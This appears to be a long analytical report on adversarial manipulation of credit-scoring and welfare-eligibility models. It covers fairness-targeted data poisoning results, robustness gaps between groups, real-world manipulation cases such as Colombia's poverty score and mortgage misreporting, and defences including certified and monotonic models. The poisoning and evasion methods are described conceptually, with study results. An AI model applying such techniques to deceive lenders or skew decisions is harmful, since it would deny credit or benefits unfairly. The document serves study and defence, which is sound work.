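| Model | Attack | Accuracy | Approval-rate gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Anchoring | −6.5 | +37.2 | +37.0 |
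| Logistic regression | Proportional | −23.5 | +78.2 | +82.8 |
| Decision tree | Anchoring | −10.0 | −4.1 | +21.4 |
| Decision tree | Proportional | −21.5 | +63.7 | +76.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | Anchoring | −1.5 | −8.3 | −1.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | Proportional | −18.5 | +15.2 | +32.4 |

The nearest-neighbours model gives each applicant the most common label among the most similar past records. The anchoring attack failed against this model and even narrowed its gaps between groups.

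A lender would notice the proportional attack's accuracy loss of around 20 points, although *Adversarial Bias* calls the attack stealthy because it maintains overall performance. Such a loss is hard to avoid when the gap between groups is this large. In the example with 100 people in each group, a model that approved all of A and rejected all of B would be right about 60 people in A and 40 in B, for an accuracy of 50%. The anchoring attack on logistic regression is more worrying because it opened a gap of more than 30 points while lowering accuracy by only 6.5 points. However, it also doubled the size of the training set, which a lender would be likely to notice.

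It is also unclear whom these attacks harmed. About 30% of borrowers in the German data are bad risks, and *Adversarial Bias* gives 29.87% as the share of people with the favourable outcome, so it probably has the two labels reversed. If so, the attack pushed the group it calls advantaged towards rejection. According to UCI's corrected edition of the data, the variable used for gender also gives single men the same code as women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from it. The results show that poisoning can create a gap between two groups in a credit table, but they are not evidence about discrimination between men and women.

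### Why a fairness constraint can help an attacker

Some developers train a model to keep its equalised odds gap below a limit, which Chang and colleagues found can make the model easier to poison. Their attacker uses this fairness constraint to cause general failure.

Suppose a lender trains a model on 1,000 people in group A and 100 in group B, and 60% of each group repaid. The model wrongly rejects 50 of the 600 good borrowers in A and 5 of the 60 in B, or 8.3% of each. An attacker then adds 60 records of people in B who repaid although everything else in their files pointed to default. A model without a constraint treats these records as exceptions and still rejects applicants with similar files.

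In the training data, however, the model now appears to wrongly reject 65 of 120 good borrowers in B, or 54%. If the model has to satisfy equalised odds, it must close the gap between B and A. It can approve more people in B who look like defaulters, most of whom really would default, or it can reject more good borrowers in A. If it only rejected more good borrowers in A, the 60 added records would lead it to reject another 275 of them.

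Chang and colleagues tested this on COMPAS with logistic regression. In the weaker version of their attack, the attacker only chooses which genuine records to add and leaves their labels correct. Someone who controls how an institution samples its data could do this. The table shows the results when the added records equal 10% of the clean data:

| Limit on the gap in training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Gap on test data, clean | Gap on test data, poisoned |
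|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 87.6% | 21 points | 26 points |
| 10 points | 94.0% | 80.6% | 11 points | 29 points |
| 1 point | 93.5% | 73.1% | 6 points | 37 points |
| 0 | 87.4% | 71.6% | 7 points | 53 points |

Every constrained model lost more accuracy than the unconstrained one, and stricter constraints made the poisoned model less accurate. The constrained models also ended up less fair than the unconstrained one, because they had balanced their errors on records that didn't represent the population. The smaller racial group lost more accuracy without a constraint, while the larger group lost more with one.

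These figures look worse than a lender should expect because of how Chang and colleagues prepared the data. Logistic regression is only 66.6% accurate on the full COMPAS data, so they kept the 60% of records easiest to predict, which raised accuracy to about 94%. They then gave the attacker the difficult records they had removed. Most of the records the attacker chose belonged to the smallest combination of race and outcome. That combination made up roughly 16% of the full data but only 7% of the filtered data, or about 150 people, so about 210 added records could outnumber it. A lender that trained on all its data would already have the difficult cases, and the attacker would need more records to outweigh them.

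The same attack did less harm on census data, where Chang and colleagues removed only the hardest 10% of records. For the model with a limit of 0, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 90.1% and the gap rose from 3 to 19 points.

In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) repeated Chang and colleagues' sampling attack on COMPAS with a different type of linear model. The attack again reduced accuracy but caused much less unfairness. With a limit of 10 points, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, while the gap narrowed from 10.3 to 6.9 points. With a limit of 0, the gap rose to 15.6 points, compared with 53 in the original study.

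They also designed an attack that can be adjusted to focus more on accuracy or more on fairness, and tested it on models trained for demographic parity as well. The table shows the gap on test data when the attacker targets only fairness and again adds only genuine records. Each column uses the measure that the model was trained to satisfy.

| Limit on the gap in training | Equalised odds gap, clean | Equalised odds gap, poisoned | Approval-rate gap, clean | Approval-rate gap, poisoned |
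|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 10.8 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| 10 points | 10.3 | 14.8 | 16.9 | 16.8 |
| 7 points | 8.6 | 16.4 | 10.7 | 10.9 |
| 5 points | 8.2 | 18.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |

A strict equalised odds constraint again made the model more vulnerable, but under demographic parity the attack barely changed the gap. This is probably because demographic parity compares whole groups, whereas equalised odds also compares people with a particular outcome, who may be few enough for an attacker to outnumber. However, with a limit of 5 points, accuracy on clean data was only 76.8% under demographic parity, compared with 94.8% under equalised odds. An attacker who could also alter facts in the records still raised the gap under demographic parity from 9.5 to 15.9 points.

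None of this is a good reason to drop fairness constraints, because the unconstrained model in Chang and colleagues' test had a 21-point gap before any attack.

### Groups at different distances from the cut-off

An attack that isn't aimed at a group can still harm one group more than another. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) call a model biased in its robustness if one group lies much closer to the decision boundary than others. They calculate the share of each group that is both classified correctly and more than a distance τ from the boundary, then compare the groups over a range of values of τ.

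They illustrate this with two models that classify every point correctly. With the same budget, an attacker can change the decision on 70% of one group and 30% of the other under the first model, but on 30% of each group under the second. Both models score the same on ordinary fairness measures, because neither makes any errors until someone attacks it.

Groups of applicants can differ in their distance from the decision boundary for simple reasons. Ana has a credit history of 0.5 and a *z* of −0.8. A younger applicant with the same income and utilisation but a history of 0.2 has a *z* of −0.2. Both get loans, but an attacker who can change *z* by 0.5 can get only the younger applicant rejected.

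Whether a group near the cut-off gains or loses depends on the attacker's goal, which the general definition leaves out. Suppose the lender decides every case correctly, approving 60 people and rejecting 40 in each of groups A and B. The attacker's budget is large enough to change the decision on 6 approved and 4 rejected people in A, and on 24 approved and 16 rejected people in B.

| Attack | Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
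|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Rejection-directed | 54 | 36 | 94% | 76% |
| Approval-directed | 64 | 76 | 96% | 84% |
| Untargeted | 58 | 52 | 90% | 60% |

Group B loses far more loans under the rejection-directed attack and gains more under the approval-directed one. The lender makes more errors in group B every time, but only false rejections deny loans to people who would repay. Testers therefore need to measure distances separately for approved and rejected members of each group.

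Nanda and colleagues measured distances to the decision boundary on four sets of photographs, two of them of faces. For neural networks, they could only estimate the distance. A successful attack gives an upper limit, since the boundary can't be further away than the altered image, and a separate method gives a lower limit. In almost all cases, some groups were less robust than others, including groups defined by race or gender. These results show that the problem is common in neural networks, but they don't measure how large it is in a credit portfolio.

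### When manipulation costs some groups more

Two people equally far from the cut-off may not find it equally easy to cross. One may have a relative who can lend her the money to clear her credit card for a month, while the other would have to pay for a short-term loan. In theoretical papers from 2019, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, and separately Milli and colleagues, studied what happens when manipulation is more expensive for one group than another and the decision-maker responds to it.

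Suppose members of A can afford to lower their *z* by up to 0.5 and members of B by up to 0.2, without becoming any more likely to repay. The lender wants to lend to people whose true *z*, before any manipulation, is below 0. Each row of the table shows a possible cut-off and the highest true *z* at which different people can still get a loan:

| Cut-off | Anyone who doesn't manipulate | Manipulators in A | Manipulators in B |
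|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0 | Below 0.5 | Below 0.2 |
| −0.2 | Below −0.2 | Below 0.3 | Below 0 |
| −0.35 | Below −0.35 | Below 0.15 | Below −0.15 |
| −0.5 | Below −0.5 | Below 0 | Below −0.3 |

If the lender leaves its cut-off at 0, it approves risky people in both groups, but more of them in A. Tightening it to −0.5 gives the right result for manipulators in A, but people in B with a true *z* between −0.3 and 0 now can't get a loan even if they manipulate as much as they can. At −0.35, the lender approves some people in A whom it should refuse and refuses some in B whom it should approve. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan show that this pattern arises when the decision-maker chooses its best response to groups with unequal costs.

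Honest applicants do worst. Ben's *z* is −0.2, so the original lender approved him on his true finances. At a cut-off of −0.5, he has to misstate them to get the loan. Milli and colleagues use "social burden" to mean how much qualified people have to do or spend to get a favourable decision. They prove that a stricter rule which benefits the institution raises this burden, and show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

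A benefits office that demands more evidence because some claimants lie creates a similar burden. A claimant with a permanent address and a printer can easily supply another document, while someone in temporary housing may give up a benefit they are entitled to.

Separate cut-offs for the two groups would correct the average difference between them, but anti-discrimination law may forbid a lender to use group membership this way. Separate cut-offs also wouldn't help honest people in A, who would still compete with manipulators from their own group. The lender could avoid tightening its cut-off if it relied more on facts that are hard to misreport, though those facts might also favour one group.

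### When manipulation corrects a mistake

Some manipulation may be worth tolerating. As Eli's case showed, a lie that reverses a mistaken rejection can benefit both the borrower and the lender. A model that often rejects good borrowers in one group might become fairer if members of that group learned to manipulate it.

How often this happens depends on how many of the people who get a loan this way would repay it. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate and everyone with a *z* between 0 and 0.5 lowers it enough to get a loan. The probability of default at the midpoint of this range is 56%, so of every 100 such people, about 44 repay and 56 default. The manipulation corrects 44 mistaken rejections, but the lender loses 236 at the earlier prices.

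With the stricter cut-off of −1.6, which suits the five-to-one cost ratio, manipulation looks much more benign. Among people up to 0.5 above that cut-off, about 79 in 100 would repay, and the lender would lose only about 25 on them in total. Most rejections in this range are therefore mistakes in hindsight, although the lender had a sound financial reason for each. Whether they are unjust depends on whether the lender owes an applicant a loan because he would repay it, or only a fair estimate of his risk.

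The case is stronger when the estimate is unfair. Suppose the model overstates *z* by 0.5 for everyone in group B. People in B whose score is between 0 and 0.5 have a true *z* below 0, so they should get loans under the lender's own rule. If they could all lower their scores by 0.5, manipulation would cancel the model's error.

But with the costs in the previous example, they can lower their scores by only 0.2, so those between 0.2 and 0.5 still don't get loans. Members of A, whom the model judged correctly, can lower theirs by 0.5 and get loans they shouldn't. Manipulation then corrects some injustice in B but gives A a larger advantage. It doesn't help people in B who answer truthfully, and if the lender responds with a stricter cut-off, they are worse off.

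Correcting the model avoids these problems, and the mathematics used for poisoning can help. Nalmpantis and colleagues reversed the sign of λ in the influence attack, so that the added records narrowed the gap between groups instead of widening it. They point out that the gap should reach zero at some value of λ, and call the result a perfectly fair system.

Two groups can have no gap on one measure and a large gap on another. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and B has 60 people who would repay a loan. If a lender approved 60 people in A, all of whom would repay, and 60 in B, only 30 of whom would, the approval rates would match, but half of the creditworthy people in B would be without a loan.

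## Do people manipulate decision models outside the laboratory?

People manipulate the facts that lenders and public agencies rely on. Researchers have found signs of it in mortgage applications, insolvency filings and welfare records. Nearly all of these people wanted a favourable decision for themselves or for someone whose approval would benefit them, and most simply reported something false. There is much less evidence that anyone has found and exploited errors in a credit model.

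### A poverty score in Colombia

From 1994 to 2003, Colombia used a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. Local officials interviewed households about their homes, education and income, and a computer program from the central government turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In urban areas, people who scored 47 or less qualified. The score was a fixed weighted sum, much like a traditional credit scorecard, except that a low score led to approval.

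Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined about 18 million urban records. Municipal officials received the scoring formula some time after July 1997. If nobody manipulates a score, about as many people should be just below a cut-off as just above it. From 1998 onwards, however, the number of people at each score dropped sharply at exactly 47, the cut-off, and the drop grew over the following years. National household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits, show no such drop.

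Economists call an excess of records on the favourable side of a cut-off "bunching". It is good evidence of manipulation but doesn't show who did it, so Camacho and Conover looked for other evidence. They recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and found that most matched the recorded scores. Whoever manipulated the records had therefore mostly changed the answers, not the final score.

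They then looked for places where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. This identified about 415,000 people, of whom 97% scored below the cut-off and 91% were interviewed after 1997. In one municipality, the records show interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31, and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk handled every record.

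Such records suggest that the manipulation came from officials rather than from households copying their neighbours. The link with politics suggests the same, since the drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only in the six months before a vote. Camacho and Conover (2011), the published version, describes the officials' earlier habit of scheduling interviews around elections as strategic and the later changes to scores as corrupt.

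By a rough estimate, three million people had their scores changed, about a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover found that scores had been lowered but not raised, so in lending terms the manipulation was approval-directed. The data don't show how officials chose whom to help, and the identical records suggest that they changed many in bulk.

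A score of 31 is 16 points below 47, so whoever filled in those 45,000 records was not trying to find the smallest change that would work, which is the aim of many laboratory attacks. They could reuse a set of answers once it had worked, but the repetition later exposed them.

In 2003, Colombia introduced a new questionnaire with a secret formula. Individuals still manipulated the new system, according to work by Bottia and colleagues that Camacho and Conover cite.

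### Borrowers, debtors and claimants

Households also manipulate scores without help from officials. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) studied a national welfare programme in Georgia and found substantial bunching at a score where benefits change, which they attribute to manipulation by households.

The most direct evidence of manipulation in lending comes from *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015). Significantly more mortgage borrowers reported personal assets just above a round number than just below it. There is no obvious honest reason for this, since a family is as likely to have $99,000 as $101,000. Borrowers who reported assets just above the threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, compared with an average delinquency rate of 20% in the sample. Where the lender had not verified the assets, the difference was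 more than 40 points.

These borrowers were improving their own records, presumably to get a mortgage or better terms. The bunching doesn't show that they knew anything about the lender's model, because a round number may look more impressive whether or not a model treats it differently. The group above the threshold must also include honest borrowers, so those who misreported may have been riskier than the figures suggest.

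Garmaise's results suggest that misreporting is a warning sign of default, but a much weaker one than in laboratory tests that alter only defaulters' records, such as the Lending Club study by Niewzwaag and colleagues.

Misreporting doesn't always mean a higher risk of default. Mikhed, Raina and colleagues (2023) studied insolvent debtors after a policy change required those above a certain income to repay more. Some reported an income just below that level, and they were less likely than others to default on their repayment plans. This fits the idea that they had hidden income. Unlike the mortgage borrowers, who probably had less money than they claimed, these debtors probably had more. Their manipulation cost creditors an estimated 12% to 36% of the total payout per filing, so a lender can lose money to misreporting even when the borrower keeps up with the payments.

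Weak verification makes manipulation easier. In *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014) analysed mortgages from a major US bank between 2004 and 2008. They identified falsified borrower information as a problem of loans that required little documentation, which the industry called "liar's loans".

### Measuring how easily people can change their behaviour

The studies described so far detected manipulation after the fact. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) caused manipulation so that they could measure it. They gave 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi an app modelled on those of digital lenders, which score applicants by how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted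 about them, such as whether they had a high income.

In some weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed their normal behaviour. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assume that each extra step away from normal behaviour is more troublesome than the last. If *x*₀ is someone's normal number of texts, *x* the new number, β the reward per text and *c* the cost parameter, the person chooses *x* to maximise

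β*x* − ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)²

The best choice is to change the behaviour by β/*c*. A low *c* therefore means that a small reward produces a large change. The last column below applies this formula to a reward of one US cent per action:

| Behaviour in a week | Estimated cost *c* | Predicted increase |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
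| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were far easier to manipulate than calls. Participants had some control even over incoming messages and calls. Those paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Complex measures, such as day-to-day variation in the number of texts, were harder to change than simple counts.

Laboratory attacks usually treat a feature as either mutable or fixed, whereas these behaviours varied widely in how hard they were to change. The difficulty also varied between people. Those at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th, which supports the assumption in theoretical work on fairness that manipulation is harder for some people than for others. Reporting good technical skills made only a 9% difference, so a lender couldn't easily identify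 the best manipulators.

Costs like these are hard to estimate without an experiment. In an earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), the researchers asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond. The predicted costs were generally too low, but they had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. Answers to hypothetical survey questions distinguished poorly between behaviours. According to the 2026 online appendix, the answers implied that calls with people outside the participant's contacts were about 1.5 times as costly to change as texts sent, but the ratio measured in the experiment was about 55.

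### What people do when they know the rule

In the final stage, the app rewarded participants if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants knew only this goal. Others also saw the formula and could use a calculator to see what different behaviour would earn. The standard formula for income added money for each call made and each text received, and deducted money for each text sent.

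Participants who could not see the formula made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what it rewarded, while those who could see it made more calls and sent fewer texts. Neither group's changes were estimated precisely enough to be conclusive alone, but the pattern held across all the prediction tasks. The estimated change in behaviour was in the rewarded direction 38.5% of the time when the formula was hidden and 75.4% of the time when it was visible.

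Disclosing the standard rule also made its predictions worse. Its typical error, the gap between what each person was paid and what they should have received, rose by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. The researchers also built a rule that used the measured costs to anticipate manipulation, mainly by giving less weight to behaviours that were easy to change. When participants could see this rule, its error was $4.13, 9.3% above that of the standard rule when hidden.

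The experiment shows that people with no technical training can game a simple formula when they can see it, but not how many would do so to get a loan. The researchers invited participants to change their behaviour and paid them for it, so nobody had to lie or risk an accusation of fraud. The formulas had at most three inputs, and phone use predicted income only weakly.

People outside experiments also act on guesses about what a decision-maker wants. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that Björkegren and colleagues cite, one of the five most common reasons for saving in a mobile money account was to qualify for a larger loan. Such saving may be genuine, and it may even make the borrower less risky to lend to. In Indonesia, according to another study they cite, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport ownership by 16% in a later survey, to look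 poorer.

### Deceiving the check or exploiting the model

A lender can approve the wrong person because it accepted a false fact or because its model gave the wrong answer for true ones. The attacker deceived the verification step if a model that always gave the right answer for the facts it received would also have approved the application. If that model would have refused, the attacker exploited an error in the lender's model.

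Most of the field evidence concerns verification of the information given to the model. The Colombian formula worked as intended on the answers it received, but many of them were false. Identity theft is an even clearer case. If a criminal applies in the name of someone with excellent credit, the score may be accurate for the person named on the form. A more robust model would not help, because the error is about who is applying. The masks and deepfakes that people used against ID.me's identity checks also targeted verification, as would a payslip forged with an image generator.

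AI-made forgeries could still make attacks on the model easier by letting applicants falsify facts that were previously too hard to fake. Verified income, which a tester might treat as fixed, would then become a feature that applicants could change. The forgeries don't reveal where a model is weak, however.

By contrast, every text and call in the Kenyan participants' records was real, so no document check would have caught the manipulation. The participants misled the formula only because it used texting and calling habits to estimate income.

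Most laboratory attacks on credit models combine the two. They alter a stated income or balance, assuming that nobody checks it, and they choose the alteration by searching for the model's errors. Their success rates therefore apply only to alterations that verification misses. For example, if a lender's checks caught 80% of MoEvA2's alterations, whether or not they fooled the model, its 97.5% success rate against a Lending Club neural network would fall to 19.5%.

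Published work on fraud often blurs this distinction. *Anatomy of Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending Fraud* (Coita, Machado and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 publications and found no standard definition of fraud. The types it describes include identity theft and misrepresentation, but also Ponzi schemes and predatory lending, in which the investor or borrower is the victim. None of these requires finding a flaw in a scoring model.

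At least one of the publications that Coita and colleagues list predicts loan defaults. An honest borrower can default after losing a job, so detection rates from such work are weak evidence about deliberate deception. Coita and colleagues also warn that models often miss fraud because it is rare. Their review is useful for learning how people cheat on lending platforms, but not for counting attacks on credit models.

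Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent several months studying a digital lender's approval patterns, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. The fraudster worked out how the algorithm behaved, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. This is close to the query-based attacks in the research literature, but it is a single press report, and it is unclear from the quoted passage how much the fraudster relied on false identities.

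### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues, a group of researchers from industry and universities, argued against laboratory attacks in a 2022 position paper whose title includes the claim that real attackers "don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to design a real attack.

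*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Real intruders cannot see inside a deployed model, and its operators don't let outsiders query it. The features are also tightly constrained and depend on one another. The paper describes simple changes made without knowledge of the model as a more practical threat.

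Field evidence from lending and welfare supports much of this. A mortgage borrower can round up her assets, and an official can copy the same answers 45,000 times, without using projected gradient descent.

But the argument is weaker for credit scores than for network security. Lenders have to tell applicants their decisions, so an outsider can learn something from each one, as the fraudster in the Bloomberg story did. When the model is a weighted sum, its weights are the gradient. Colombian officials received the weights for their model in a government pamphlet, and the Kenyan participants saw those for their model on a phone screen. Both groups could see which answers or behaviours would help without calculating a gradient.

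The lack of attackers who compute gradients is therefore poor evidence that nobody exploits models, but better evidence about which methods attackers use. An attacker who can read the model's formula can skip the gradient calculation, and one who can't may find it easier to lie about income or steal an identity than to train a substitute model.

### Has anyone caused rejections or general failure?

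The field cases have a common direction, even where the manipulator tried to look poorer:

| Case | Who changed the facts or behaviour | Whose decision was at stake | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian poverty score | Mainly local officials | Other people's | Eligibility for benefits |
| Georgian welfare programme | Households | Their own | Benefits |
| Mortgage applications | Borrowers | Their own | Probably approval or better terms |
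| Insolvency filings | Debtors | Their own | Lower repayments |
| Kenyan experiment | Participants | Their own | A larger payment |
| Digital lender in the Bloomberg story | A fraudster | The fraudster's applications | Loans |

None of these cases involves an outsider who got someone else's application refused or tried to make a lender's model worse in general, and none involves deliberate poisoning of a credit model's training data. Manipulated records could still damage a model by accident. For example, if a lender trained a model on the mortgage applications in Garmaise's study, it would learn from overstated assets, even though the borrowers were only trying to improve their own chances.

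This pattern fits the attackers' likely incentives, but it also reflects what researchers look for. Bunching studies test for more people than expected on the favourable side of a cut-off. This method is well suited to finding applicants who want approval, but it would miss an attacker who altered a handful of records to get particular people refused.

An attack that made a model worse in general would be hard to recognise. A lender that saw its model getting worse might blame a recession or a change in its customers. Camacho and Conover had to rule out similar explanations, because Colombia had a recession in 1999, soon after the suspicious pattern appeared. They could do so only by using household surveys that nobody had a reason to manipulate, and a lender may have no comparable data.

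*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) asked practitioners about AI systems in general. Asking practitioners can help establish which attacks are plausible, but they can report only the attacks they noticed, and their employers may not want to publicise those.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose lenders detected 5% of attacks that caused rejections and made one in ten of those public. After 100 such attacks, there would still be a 61% chance that no report had appeared. These rates are invented, but the real ones are unknown. A lender could learn more by investigating 300 randomly chosen rejections with a method that reliably detects tampering. If it found none, it could be about 95% confident that tampering affected no more than 1% of its rejections.

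Victims of tampering are poorly placed to report it. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of a negative score from Dun & Bradstreet. She later obtained a score that showed very good credit standing, but the company cited trade secrets and would not clearly explain the first one. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with her data, but a victim of tampering could face the same refusal.

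In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case that trade secrecy does not give companies an absolute right to withhold such explanations. This should make it easier for people to discover false entries in their files. Bauer and colleagues also expect what a company reveals to one customer to become known to others before long, so better explanations could give more applicants the kind of knowledge that helped the Kenyan participants game the formula.

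## Which defences work against which kind of attack?

Since most known manipulators want a favourable decision, a lender could reasonably concentrate on preventing false approvals. This usually causes some extra false rejections, and it does not protect a good borrower from someone who wants them refused.

### Guarding against one error

The crudest one-sided defence is a stricter cut-off. Moving the cut-off from 0 to −0.5 stops Cal, who can only reach −0.1 with a budget of 0.1, but it also denies Ben a loan if he answers truthfully. A lender that rejected everybody would make no false approvals, so a measure of safety against them means little without the share of good borrowers still approved.

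Training can do better than a stricter cut-off if it also changes the weights. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, let the developer assign a cost *C* to each kind of error an attacker might cause. Training then adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. With two classes, the penalty for one record is proportional to

ln(1 + *C* · e^(−*J*))

*J* is a guaranteed lower limit on the model's margin in favour of the correct answer after any attack within the budget. Suppose the lender sets *C* to 1 for false approvals and 0 for false rejections. Cal's margin can fall to −0.1, which gives a penalty of 0.74, while Dee's can fall only to 1.6, which gives a penalty of 0.18. Ben's penalty is zero no matter how easily an attacker could get him refused.

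Zhang and Evans tested the method on handwritten digits and compared it with a network trained to resist every kind of error. When the only errors that mattered were other digits passing as a 1, the number of images without a guarantee fell from 198 to 12, out of 8,865, and accuracy on unaltered images did not fall. The gain was smaller when half of the 90 possible confusions mattered, those that start from an odd digit. The share of images without a guarantee then fell from 14.5% to 10.0%. A lender that only approves or rejects applications has just two possible errors, so it can't narrow its focus as far as the first test did. Zhang and Evans warned that their technique worked only for toy models and simple attacks.

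### A guarantee for rejected applicants

For the example lender, the guarantee is easy to work out. Dee's *z* is 2.1. If she changes income and utilisation by at most ε each, income can lower *z* by 2ε and utilisation by 3ε, so

*z* after the attack ≥ 2.1 − 5ε

This stays at 0 or above as long as ε is at most 0.42, and the lender rejects at 0, so Dee stays rejected whatever search method she uses. Cal's guarantee covers only changes of up to 0.08. If applicants could also falsify their credit history, the 5 would become 7 and Dee's guarantee would shrink to 0.30. The guarantee therefore depends on the lender being right about which facts applicants can change.

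Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, extended this calculation to a type of neural network. They assume that only one class needs protection, and give financial fraud detection as an example. Their network's risk score *g* is a convex function, meaning that it curves upwards and never falls below a straight line drawn along its slope at any point. The line therefore gives a lower limit on the score after an attack. In the simplest version, a flagged record stays flagged for any change to each fact smaller than

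*g*(*x*) / (sum of the absolute slopes of *g* at *x*)

Suppose a lender scores applicants only on utilisation, *u*, using the formula 4*u*² − 1, and rejects those who score above 0. An applicant with a utilisation of 0.8 has a score of 1.56 and a slope of 6.4, so the guarantee is 1.56/6.4, or about 0.24. The true distance to the cut-off is 0.3, so the guarantee is cautious, and it never exceeds the true distance.

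The same calculation fails for approved applicants. Someone with a utilisation of 0.4 has a score of −0.36 and a slope of 3.2, so the calculation puts the rise needed for a rejection at 0.11. Because the score curves upwards, a rise of just over 0.10 is enough. For a convex network, the calculation therefore gives a guarantee only against false approvals. The linear lender's score has no curvature, so the guarantee holds in both directions, and Ana's approval withstands any change below 0.16.

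A convex score is also less flexible than an ordinary one, since any average of two approved records must be approved too. Pfrommer and colleagues make it more flexible by giving the network extra inputs, such as each fact's distance from its average, and they shrink the guarantee to account for these inputs. They tested the method on malware and images but not on credit data, and its guarantees were competitive with those of other methods and far quicker to compute.

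### What monotonic models prevent

In a monotonic model, moving a particular fact in one direction can never lower the risk score. For two records that differ only in fact *j*:

if *x*ⱼ ≤ *x*′ⱼ, then *F*(*x*) ≤ *F*(*x*′)

An applicant can easily make more credit applications but can't delete those already on file. An ordinary tree ensemble might give someone with six recent applications a lower risk score than someone with five. If the model is monotonic in the number of applications, an extra one never helps.

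The rule works well in malware detection, where the easiest attack is to add harmless content to a malicious program. In lending, the easiest lie is often a claim that should improve the score if it were true. The example formula is monotonic in all three facts, but Cal still gets his loan by overstating his income and understating his card use.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, therefore added four other rules:

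| Rule | What it would mean for a lender |
|---|---|
| Stability | Changing one chosen fact can't move the score by more than a fixed amount |
| High confidence | If the model is confident enough of default, changing facts that are cheap to fake can't produce an approval |
| Redundancy | To reverse a confident rejection, the applicant must change at least one fact in each of several groups |
| Small neighbourhood | Small changes to all the facts, relative to how much each normally varies, move the score only slightly |

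Stability and the small-neighbourhood rule limit movement in both directions, while the other two protect only rejections. The example formula fails the high-confidence rule even for the riskiest possible applicant, who has the lowest income, full card use and no credit history. This person has a *z* of 3.5 and a 97% chance of default, but could lower *z* to −1.5 and get a loan by completely falsifying income and card use. To satisfy the rule, the lender would have to limit the combined effect of those two facts and rely more on credit history.

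The software enforces a rule by searching for a pair of records that breaks it, retraining the model under a constraint that excludes the pair, and repeating until no such pair exists. The process can end without finding a suitable model. When it succeeds, the rule holds for every possible record, including types of applicant the lender has never seen. A Twitter spam-account detector that satisfied five rules caught 5.4% less spam than an ordinary gradient-boosting model and had a 0.1% higher false positive rate.

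### Trees that expect an attack

A decision tree normally picks the test that best separates good borrowers from bad ones. Suppose splitting 100 past borrowers at a utilisation of 0.45 classifies 90 correctly, but 30 of those are close enough to the threshold for an attacker to move them across, leaving 60 correct in the worst case. A split on credit history classifies 80 correctly, and an attacker can move only five of those, leaving at least 75 correct. Ordinary training picks the utilisation split, but robust training picks the credit history split because it classifies more borrowers correctly in the worst case.

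Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, built this into gradient boosting. Working out the exact worst case for every split would take too long, so the software compares four cases: everybody near the threshold stays put, all move to one side, all move to the other, or the two sides swap. On a small diabetes dataset, the average smallest change that fooled the model rose from 0.047 to 0.114, and accuracy rose slightly. On a genetics dataset, that average rose from 0.034 to 0.054, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. These attacks were untargeted, so the averages don't show whether the models became harder to push towards approval, rejection or both.

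A lender that knows which errors it wants to prevent can use the method in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, which sets separate limits on how far an attacker is assumed to raise or lower each input. To prevent false approvals, the lender could allow for large increases in income but no decreases, and assume that nobody alters the records of people who would repay. In a test on spam links posted on Twitter, the total cost of a successful attack was 10.6 times as high for the best model as for an ordinary one. The simulated attacker could see the whole model and used the exact search by Kantchelian and colleagues, adapted to the defence's cost assumptions. This is a strong test, but the figure depends on those assumptions matching real attackers' costs.

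Robust training can also produce a poor model that still has high accuracy. One robust forest, trained with equal budgets for all features, was 92% accurate on data where 90% of records belonged to the same class, but its AUC was only 0.75. It rarely predicted the less common class, and a credit model with the same fault would approve almost everyone.

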